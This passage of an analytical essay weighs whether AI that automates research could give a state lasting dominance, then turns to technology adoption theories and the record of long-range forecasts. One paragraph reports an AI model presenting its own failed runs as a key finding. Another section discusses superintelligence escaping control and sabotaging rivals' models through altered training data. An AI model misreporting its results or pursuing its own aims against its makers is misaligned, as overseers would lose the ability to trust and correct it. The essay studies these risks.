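There are reasons to doubt that it does. The laboratories run far larger experiments, many of them in parallel, and seldom have a quick and reliable score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, although with so few problems this could be chance. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, has also improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The people who made the strongest attempts first measured how much results varied by chance and then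 ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

The study also found that none of the models' 540 final submissions contained an important component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, which makes this result less telling. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time for either group to invent something.

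Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into two existing models of AI progress but stress that the results are naive extrapolations. In a model from the AI Futures Project, improvements in taste alone became self-accelerating in 88% of simulations, up from 51%, and the median arrival date of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. In an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, progress became self-sustaining under most assumptions if AI ran the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress was self-sustaining only under more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

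The remaining human share therefore matters a great deal, and the research group Epoch AI has tested how much of its own work AI can do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November results, none of six models met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the main findings.

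An earlier round in October gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a tight limit on response length that 22% of runs produced no answer, then mistakenly presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a fully automated laboratory, an error like that could misdirect later research before anyone noticed.

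Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the results somewhat understate how much work AI can already do. The top score in October was 65%, and it rose by 17 points with the next version of Fable, if the two rounds are comparable. Epoch's tasks also differ from those of the leading laboratories, because Epoch studies AI instead of building it.

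Tests of judgement have had similar results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what scientists later published. The AI systems picked similar broad directions but were much worse at anticipating specific methods. Agreement with people is an imperfect measure because a good idea that every scientist missed would count as a failure.

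These tests suggest that AI can already speed up research that has a clear goal and can be scored quickly, but that people still have to choose many of the problems and catch the mistakes. This human work limits the overall speedup, just as experiments do. If a fifth of the research stays at human speed, the whole cannot go more than five times faster. Sarma and colleagues regard how much AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, and want laboratories to track it in a standard way. They suggest that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI ever automates more than half of the research.

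### What the mathematical results of 2026 show

The best evidence of AI's intellectual ability comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof came from work with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The community behind Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, certified it the next day.

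The same month OpenAI released a proof, also the work of AI, that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer. Maier (2026) describes it in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Another OpenAI result solved a long-standing problem in linear programming, the mathematics of making the best use of limited resources, as Huiberts (2026) explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

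These results show that AI can do more than repeat what people already know. They support the early steps of the argument, since AI research also needs new mathematics and algorithms, and matrix multiplication is the main operation in training AI. But an exponent describes how the number of operations grows for extremely large matrices, and methods with very low exponents have often been slower than ordinary ones at practical sizes. Companies were also already solving huge linear programs routinely, so a better theoretical guarantee may not help them much.

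The results are even weaker evidence about weapons or growth. A mathematician can check a proof without building anything, and a computer can check millions of lines. A new missile needs materials, factories and test flights, and a new product needs customers. AI performance is uneven even in purely digital work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on software, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

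### Turning capability into power

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military advantage, "subnuclear dominance" and strategic monopoly. A state with subnuclear dominance could defeat rivals in most confrontations but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. This advantage might come, for example, from advanced drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A strategic monopoly would require something that removes the nuclear threat, such as a way to track every submarine and mobile launcher, or a missile defence that stops any retaliation.

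A cyberweapon is software, so a state could use it within days, well inside the three-month deadline. Tracking submarines across whole oceans would probably take large numbers of new sensors, and for missile defence the state would have to manufacture, test and deploy interceptors. A superintelligent designer could speed all this up, but three months is very little time to build a system that has to work the first time against an enemy with hundreds of warheads. A short lead is therefore much more likely to give subnuclear dominance than a monopoly.

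Economic growth takes longer still. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI agents turn capital into labour, so a country's power will depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. That could change the balance of power between states over a decade. But even if AI made an economy grow by 30% a year, faster than any large economy ever has, it would be only about 7% larger after three months.

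A superintelligence might design a much better quantum computer or humanoid robot within the three months, but building either in quantity would take longer. In *AI 2027*, manufacturers convert car factories to make robots, but only in 2028, after superintelligence has arrived.

Supporters of the argument can fairly reply that the leader doesn't need to finish everything in three months. It could use its early advantage in cyberwarfare to slow the rival's AI project, then do the rest more slowly. This is probably the most plausible route from a short lead to lasting dominance. But even then superintelligence would not settle the contest by itself, because the leader's government would have to decide to attack a nuclear-armed state, perhaps within weeks and on the advice of a machine it barely understood.

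*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AGI would not automatically lead to geopolitical dominance. It sets out a framework of mechanisms by which the United States or China could gain or lose power, and includes the possibility that a country builds AGI and still ends up weaker.

The United States has far more computing power, so it could run more AI workers at once, but it could lose that advantage if a crisis over Taiwan cut off its supply of advanced chips. CFR notes that America attracts the most talented AI researchers while China trains close to half of the world's best, so tighter immigration rules or better jobs in China could also weaken the American position. China has fewer chips, which would limit how much work its AI could do, but its enormous manufacturing base could help it turn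 new designs into machines sooner.

Military superiority doesn't guarantee political success either. The United States had much better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and won nearly every battle, but it lost both wars because the other side was willing to keep fighting for longer. These cases don't disprove the argument, because a superintelligence might be better at strategy and persuasion as well as at weapons.

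### What rivals could do about it

A state that believed this argument would have a strong reason to stop its rival from building superintelligence first. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore conclude that a bid for monopoly would probably fail. They predict a stand-off modelled on nuclear deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power holds back because the others would sabotage any project that came close to a monopoly. Sabotage could begin with spies altering training data or hackers quietly degrading a model. If that failed, a rival could attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, or even fire missiles at it.

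Data centres would be difficult to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They also criticise proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence at a remote site, because satellites could easily spot it and China would respond before the project was finished.

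The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear explosion is easy to detect, but a laboratory could automate its research in data centres it already uses for ordinary business. The rival would have to notice, agree on a response and carry it out before the lead became too large, possibly within a few months. It might also act on a false alarm and start a war over a project that was never going to succeed. Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that faster development could stabilise relations between the powers by bringing clarity.

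The argument therefore depends in large part on whether sabotage would work. If it would, superintelligence may not decide the contest, because rivals would stop anyone from getting far enough ahead. If it wouldn't, the power that is behind has a strong incentive to strike while it still can.

### If nobody controls the result

The argument also assumes that the state that builds a superintelligence can control it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that with present safeguards, a state that automated AI research at full speed would very probably lose control. Methods that work on one generation of AI may fail on the next, and developers can't safely test the later stages in advance. A superintelligence that pursued its own aims would defeat its makers along with everyone else, so no state would win the contest.

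They compare this with the first atomic test in 1945. Some scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of more than 10% if the alternative was losing to a rival.

More caution would reduce the risk but also shrink the lead. If the leader in the earlier example stopped for one month to test its systems, it would be 10 months of ordinary progress ahead, instead of 15, when the follower reached the starting point. The fictional company in *AI 2027* faces this choice when it is about two months ahead, and the scenario has an ending for each option. In one, the company carries on and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone, Americans and Chinese alike. In the other, it slows down and keeps control of its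 AI, but stays ahead only because the government gives it other American companies' computing power.

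## The view that adoption matters more than invention

A country can be the first to develop a technology and still fall behind one that uses it more widely. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that great powers have risen by spreading general-purpose technologies throughout their economies faster than their rivals, and that a monopoly in the newest industries has mattered much less.

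Ding expects the gains from a new technology to come decades after its invention, in many industries at once, and to go to the country that adopts it most intensively. He argues against the older "leading sector" theory, in which a state rises by dominating a few fast-growing industries and taking most of the profits before others catch up. If that theory is right, the gains should come early, in those few industries, and go to the country that innovates.

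Breadth might matter more because a small gain across many industries can raise total output more than a large gain in one. If an industry that makes up 3% of an economy doubles its productivity, total output rises by about 3%. A technology that raises productivity by only 10%, but in industries that make up 60% of the economy, raises total output by about 6%.

Rivals usually learn about an important invention fairly soon, so Ding attributes the difference between countries to what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, training and professional bodies that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers. A few inventors can start a new industry, but thousands of factories need people who can install and maintain the machines.

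### Britain, the United States and Japan

Ding argues that steam engines spread too slowly to explain much of Britain's growth before about 1840, although popular histories often credit cotton and steam for its rise in the first industrial revolution. He gives more weight to iron machinery, which many trades adopted. France had scientists at least as good as Britain's and excellent engineering schools for a small elite, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, adapt and repair machines. Ding uses the case to argue that widespread practical skill can count for more than the best science. In a 2025 interview with ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, he said he was asking only how new technology gave Britain its lead in productivity, if technology was the driving force.

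During the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, the United States overtook Britain as the most productive large economy, even though German companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes and were among the leaders in electrical equipment. Ding attributes the American rise to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars, and to American colleges that trained many mechanical engineers. On this reading, spreading new methods across many industries mattered more than leading the newest ones. But America also had a huge domestic market, cheap raw materials and expensive labour, all of which would have encouraged the use of machines anyway.

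In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Wellisz (2024) recalls the American fear in the 1980s that Japan would take first place through its dominance in consumer electronics and semiconductors. The leading-sector theory gave good reason for that fear, but Japan did not take first place. Ding argues that this was because American businesses outside the electronics industry used computers more widely, and American universities trained many more people to program them. Japan's financial collapse is a competing explanation, which makes this case less conclusive.

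Three cases are a small sample, and cause and effect could run the other way, since rich countries with high wages have both the money and the motive to buy machines. Still, the theory gives a reason to put less weight on rankings based on research papers. Ding has argued elsewhere that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. If so, China's lead in influential papers overstates its prospects.

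### Why electricity took almost forty years to transform factories

The economic historian Paul David made American electrification the standard example of a technology that took decades to raise productivity. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), electricity probably first drove factory machinery the following year. Rapid productivity growth in manufacturing began only after 1919.

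In a factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel drove everything. It turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, a whole room stopped working.

Electrification then went through three stages:

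1. Owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left the shafts and belts alone. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. This could save fuel or let a mill use a distant waterfall, but work inside the factory hardly changed.
2. From the later 1890s, some owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. A group could then stand idle without wasting power.
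3. Eventually each machine got its own motor, and the shafts disappeared. Walls no longer had to support heavy equipment, so factories could be light, single-storey buildings. Engineers could arrange the machines in the order in which materials passed through them, and could change one department without shutting down the rest.

Most of the gain came in the third stage, and it came more from the new layout than from cheaper power. Owners delayed because it was unprofitable to replace serviceable buildings designed for steam and water power, as David explains in a passage quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. For large users, steam also remained cheaper than electricity for a long time. David and Wright (2003) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that electricity prices fell substantially in real terms only from about 1914 to 1917,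 as big regional power stations replaced generators in individual plants. Building the regional networks also required political change, because they had to escape regulation by individual towns.

The large gains came in the 1920s. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. According to figures in Devine's article, manufacturing output per hour of work rose by 87% in the 40 years to 1919, and then by 72% in the next ten. Output per unit of capital halved over those 40 years, then rose by about half in the 1920s. The acceleration occurred in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, as one would expect from a general-purpose technology.

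But David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and new laws then kept it low. Real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to save labour and keep reliable workers. The 1920s were also a good time to raise money for new plants. Electricity might have taken even longer to adopt without these changes, or less time if they had come earlier, so forty years is not a fixed rule.

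David expected computers to follow a similar path. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) argues that a new general-purpose technology needs new equipment, skills, organisations, laws and habits, which usually take decades to develop. He adds that a good result is not guaranteed, because companies may spend heavily on methods that prove unproductive. American productivity growth sped up in the late 1990s but slowed again after about ten years.

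### Why some armed forces adopt and others don't

Armed forces have no customers, so a theory about markets may not apply to them. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, presents a theory designed for them, called adoption-capacity theory, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). It predicts who will adopt a new way of fighting based on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Cost depends partly on whether civilian buyers already pay for the underlying technology. Change is hardest for old organisations that define their main task narrowly and spend little on experiments.

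An expensive weapon that fits existing habits should go to rich states and help the leading powers stay ahead. A cheap one that requires a new kind of organisation gives newer forces a chance to overtake older ones. When both the cost and the required change are high, few states adopt the weapon, and the first to do so can keep their advantage for a long time. The others have to find allies or ways to counter it.

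Aircraft carriers were expensive, and navies had to change a lot to use them. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, in 1918, and led the world in naval aviation, but by 1941 Japan and the United States had overtaken it. The Royal Navy saw aircraft mainly as support for its battleships, and for most of the interwar period the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft and gave them low priority. Japan, by contrast, put six carriers into a single striking force, which attacked Pearl Harbor.

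Besides the carriers themselves, a carrier force needs trained pilots, deck crews, escorts and admirals willing to plan a battle around aircraft. The Soviet Union had large shipyards and a huge military budget, but it never built a carrier force comparable to the American one.

The case also shows a limit of the theory. Japan adopted carrier warfare early and as well as anyone, which gave it about six months of victories. It still lost the war because the United States could build far more ships and train far more pilots.

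### AI as a "normal" technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. The title has misled some readers, and in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

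Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into four parts. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the social process through which use spreads. Each part has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in AI models need not cause a sudden change in the economy. They expect the largest effects to take decades.

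Safety is one of the limits on how quickly AI is adopted. The health software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Learning from experience is also slower when mistakes are dangerous. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars needed more than two decades of gradually harder tests on real roads.

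Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against counting users without measuring how much they use the product. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old, a long time in AI, but the distinction still matters.

The gap between two forecasts in the survey by Grace and colleagues is popular but weak evidence for slow diffusion. The median date for full automation of labour (2116) was 69 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence (2047). Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but both survey questions were about feasibility, so the gap cannot show how long respondents expected adoption to take.

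Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explicitly leaves out military AI, which is a large gap for anyone interested in rivalry between states. They also reject the usual idea of superintelligence. They argue that power over the world is what matters, and that people have always increased this power with tools, so AI alone should be compared with people who use AI. From this they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They admit that they have not settled how large a difference would count as meaningful, which will make the predictions hard to score.

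In November 2026 the two of them and a third researcher restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want technology to fit existing institutions. They concede that AI capabilities will probably keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and now plan to measure progress towards it regularly. The 2025 essay had mentioned this possibility but called a gradual increase in automation more likely.

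Their central claim is still that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the effects of AI more than its capabilities will. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended tasks. When they asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

The most important change is in how Kapoor and colleagues treat obstacles. People who doubt that AI will soon cure most diseases often point out that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but ask whether regulators could make trials faster, for instance by accepting more computer simulation. That makes delay partly a matter of policy, which fits Ding's theory well because countries can differ in how fast they reform. But it also makes the forty years that electrification took a poor guide to timing.

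### Where the comparison with electricity may fail

More than a billion people use AI, about four years after the release of ChatGPT. Factories had to wait for power stations, cables and motors, but AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. Much of the complementary investment that David describes is therefore in place. A defender of the diffusion view can answer that most users are still adding AI to old ways of working, as factories first used electric motors to drive their old shafts, and that the productivity data for 2026 are still mixed. This answer is reasonable, but it becomes less convincing with each year of rapid adoption.

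Unlike the electric motor, AI can also help with its own adoption. It can connect new software to old, rewrite procedures and train staff. How much time this saves depends on which steps take longest. Suppose a hospital needs six months to install a system and 18 months to test it, get approval and change how doctors work. Even if AI made installation instant, the hospital would still need 18 of the original 24 months. AI could shorten some of the other steps too, but someone has to accept responsibility for patients, and few hospitals will hand that responsibility to AI quickly.

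Slow adoption is much less of a problem for the argument from automated research, because only a few laboratories would need to adopt the technology, and they are eager to use their own product.

Weapons and codebreaking machines are harder for the theory to explain. The United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945, only weeks after the first test, and existing bomber crews could deliver them. By the end of the war, Britain had ten Colossus machines, early electronic computers that helped break high-level German messages. Wider use would have destroyed their value by alerting the Germans, who would have changed their ciphers. In such cases an advantage depends on being first and, for codebreaking, on secrecy.

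Even so, Colossus was of little use alone. At its peak, Britain's codebreaking centre employed close to 10,000 people, who intercepted, sorted and translated messages and sent the results to commanders in a form that hid their source. This was the kind of adoption Horowitz describes, but it happened inside one organisation and took a few years instead of decades.

History alone probably can't settle how fast AI will spread. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree much more about how technology changes in general than about AI itself. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, holds that each technology eventually levels off but that its successors arrive faster and faster, which would make electrification a misleading precedent. Past trends can also lead people to overestimate the pace of change. Fisher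 and Severini cite the American historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted that technological progress would become almost infinitely fast by 2025.

### Which of the three technologies it fits

The theory fits humanoid robots best. A single robot gives a country almost no advantage, and a million would matter only if companies could find work for them, maintain them and keep people safe around them.

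Humanoids may also be a transitional product. Their main selling point is that they fit into workplaces built for people, just as the first electric motors in factories fitted into buildings designed for steam. If robotics follows the same course as electrification, the largest gains will come later, when companies redesign work around machines, many of which may not need a human shape. A country that concentrated on humanoids could then miss the more valuable stage.

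Present-day AI also fits this view well, since it has uses in nearly every industry and most of them require changes in how people work. Whether superintelligence would fit is much less certain. Its advantages would depend on adoption if they came through factories, hospitals and armies, but not if they came through a cyberattack within weeks.

Quantum computing fits the theory worst, at least for codebreaking. A single machine could let an intelligence agency read a rival's messages, and the agency would want as few people as possible to know about it. But the theory applies well to defence against codebreaking. Every bank, ministry and phone company has to replace its encryption separately, so a country whose institutions did this quickly would be much less vulnerable to the machine, whoever built it. Messages that spies had already recorded would remain at risk.

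### Results that would refute it

The claim that AI's economic effects will take decades is the easiest to test. Electricity took 37 years, from 1882 to 1919, to start a boom in which manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5% a year. If AI produced growth that fast across most of the American economy by 2032, ten years after ChatGPT's release, the claim would be wrong.

Ding's theory needs a longer test, and researchers would have to take the measurements before the outcome is known. Otherwise they could always find some evidence of good training in whichever country came out ahead. They could record now what share of working hours in each industry and country involves AI, and how many people in each country can install and adapt it. If the country that led on these measures through the 2030s then lost ground in productivity to one that led only in invention, the theory would have failed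 its most important case so far.

Cheap drones are a good test of Horowitz's argument. They cost little and change how armies fight, so large, old armed forces should struggle with them more than new ones do. If the oldest armies reorganise around drones just as quickly, an organisation's age matters less than Horowitz thinks. The broader claim that adoption matters more than invention would fail if one state used a single breakthrough, held by one laboratory or agency, to force a major power to give way.

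## How long-range technology forecasts have fared

All three views rest on forecasts of what technologies will do ten to thirty years from now. People have published such forecasts for well over a century, and a few researchers have checked old ones. The success rates they report range from under 10% to about 80%, partly because they define success differently.

### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

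In 1967 Anthony Wiener and Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute think tank, published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight experts judged the list. Each expert marked every prediction from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for an absurd one. About 45 of the 100 had an average mark of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

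About 80% of the predictions about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. The panel's favourites included cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The four worst were two predictions of human hibernation, one of nuclear explosives for mining and one of cheap missile defence.

Albright attributes the gap to trends already visible in 1967. Computing and communication equipment had been getting steadily better and cheaper, so a forecaster could extend the trend, while hibernation had no such trend to extend. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which helped to keep the improvement going.

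Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, found this scoring reasonable enough that repeating it would have added little, so he looked instead at how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that responsible experts saw a "great likelihood" of each innovation on their first list, and that they would probably agree with the experts in 90 to 95% of cases. They gave odds as high as 5 to 1, or 83%, for a second list of "less likely" innovations, so they must have considered those on the first list more likely than that.

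Kahn and Wiener got 45% of their predictions right. If they gave each one a 90% chance, their average Brier score was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. But they also wrote that they were not trying to predict particular events, so they might have rejected this reading. Muehlhauser adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to estimate probabilities for the same list. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether 45% was a good result.

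### Whether something happens and when it happens

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Muehlhauser worked, later paid for a larger study. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covered 769 forecasts of at least ten years, drawn from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The research team could check 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. When forecasters gave a range of years, the event had to fall inside it.

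By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded. Kahn and Wiener were right on 12 out of 32. Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, if the guesser chose any year up to 36 years ahead and the event was equally likely at any point in a 59-year span.

| Forecasts grouped by | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Method | Numerical trends 48%, other trend analysis 41%, models 38%, games and scenarios 30%, expert opinion 16% |
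| Field | Population 41%, natural resources 40%, technology 37%, energy 31%, environment 29%, economy 19% |
| Length | Ten years 34%, 11 to 20 years 33%, more than 20 years 36% |

The comparison of methods is weaker than it looks because all the expert-opinion forecasts came from one document, a 1964 RAND study, and the numerical trends came from only three documents. The questions in the RAND study may simply have been harder.

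Longer forecasts did no worse, which is also surprising. The rule partly explains this, because it gives a ten-year forecast a window of six years and a thirty-year forecast a window of 18. The evidence on length is mixed, however. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) cites an earlier study that used the same rule and found that accuracy fell from about 38% for technology forecasts of up to ten years to 14% for longer ones.

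Of the 423 forecasts that Mullins kept for statistical analysis, 236 predicted events that had happened, but 84 of those events came too early or too late for the forecast to count as correct. Early and late errors were about equally common. This comparison excludes predicted events that never happened, so forecasters may still have been too optimistic.

Forecasts score higher when judges ask only whether a technology exists. Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged them, counting a forecast as true if anyone in the world had tested and qualified a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. The judges could also give partial credit. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022)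 gives an overall accuracy of 76%, apparently for this study.

Kott and Perconti had a good reason for this rule: armies often don't buy a new weapon until they need it, so a forecaster could be right about the technology and wrong about the politics. But the rule is generous. Seven of the nine judges who assessed a forecast of robotic scout vehicles gave it full marks, which required only a working example, not an army that relied on such vehicles. Like Albright, Kott and Perconti found a large gap between technologies for handling information and those with physical effects.

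### Strict and lenient scoring

Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether thoughtful people who weren't professional forecasters could say anything useful about the distant future. He asked the research group Arb to examine predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and scored hundreds of predictions. For predictions made at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35%, excluding ambiguous cases and near misses.

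Karnofsky called this record "fine". Asimov's successes impressed him most, such as the 1964 prediction that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by 2014. Asimov also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky concluded that today's AI forecasts, which involve far more work, deserve to be taken seriously.

Forecasts look much less accurate when scored more strictly, as Ray Kurzweil's record shows. A business partner has claimed that 86% of Kurzweil's predictions were correct or nearly so. But only four of the 59 gradable predictions (7%) on the list the partner cited came true as written. Similar grading gives success rates of about 10% for a 1998 book by the business futurist Patrick Dixon and 3% for the opening chapters of a 1997 book by the physicist Michio Kaku.

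Other assessments of Kurzweil's predictions fall in between. Karnofsky cites one that found his 1999 predictions about 2009 were right about as often as wrong, and another that found those about 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as right. The second result comes from pooling every rater's votes. If the ratings for each prediction are averaged instead, only 3 of 105 predictions round to "true".

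An individual prediction can just as easily be counted as right or wrong, depending on how strict the judge is. Kurzweil expected telephones that translate between languages in the early 2000s. Phones can now do this, about two decades late. A lenient judge would say that Kurzweil foresaw an important technology, while a strict one would mark the prediction wrong.

Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth 12 years later, but Arb marked the prediction wrong because the surrounding passage is about old people retiring to the Moon, which implies travel for the masses. Heinlein also predicted that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb first marked that prediction correct, apparently because planes have autopilots. When a reader objected in the comments on Karnofsky's essay,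 Arb's data collector agreed to change it to ambiguous, though the reader still thought it was a complete miss.

The right standard depends on the decision. A forecast that names the right technology but dates it 20 years too early can help someone choose which fields of research to watch, but not someone deciding when to build a factory. Neither standard accounts for how difficult a prediction was. Several of Kurzweil's predictions that met the strict standard were easy to get right, such as his prediction that no economic collapse would end growth.

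### Rodney Brooks and self-driving cars

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has tried to avoid these disputes by putting dates on his predictions and scoring them in public. On 1 January 2018 he published tables of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. In Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he judged that the predictions had held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall.

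Brooks was arguing against much bolder forecasts. His scorecard reproduces 20 predictions about self-driving cars that leading executives had made by 2017. The deadlines for 18 of them had passed by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those had come true. He believes people confuse how fast researchers find new ideas, how fast excitement grows, how fast companies deploy a technology and how fast the economy changes.

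His scoring of his own predictions is less straightforward. He had predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he admitted that Google's sister company Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", about eight years early. He did not mark the prediction wrong, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. During a power cut in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for help at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions.

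He has a point, since the executives had promised cars that needed no such help, and staff costs affect whether the business can make money. But passengers can hail a car with nobody at the wheel, and most of them would probably say that driverless taxis have arrived.

Brooks also predicted that such taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. In a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he agreed to count services with remote helpers and declared the prediction safe 18 months early. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026, so it would have to add 40 more in 2027 to reach 50.

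Waymo has grown faster than that. It reached 14 cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and would now have to grow about 3.6-fold by the end of 2027. In October it announced almost 250 square miles of new coverage (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Brooks will probably still be right, but he declared the result too soon.

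Self-driving cars can work without being commercially successful. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave more than 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, its busiest month there, but that its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. A claim that self-driving cars have "failed" or "succeeded" therefore needs to specify whether it refers to the technology or the business.

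A "no earlier than" prediction also has an advantage over other forecasts because it cannot fail if the technology never arrives. Only one of the 18 predictions in Brooks's table on cars includes a latest date. These predictions were a good test of the executives' optimism but are much less useful for predicting when things will happen.

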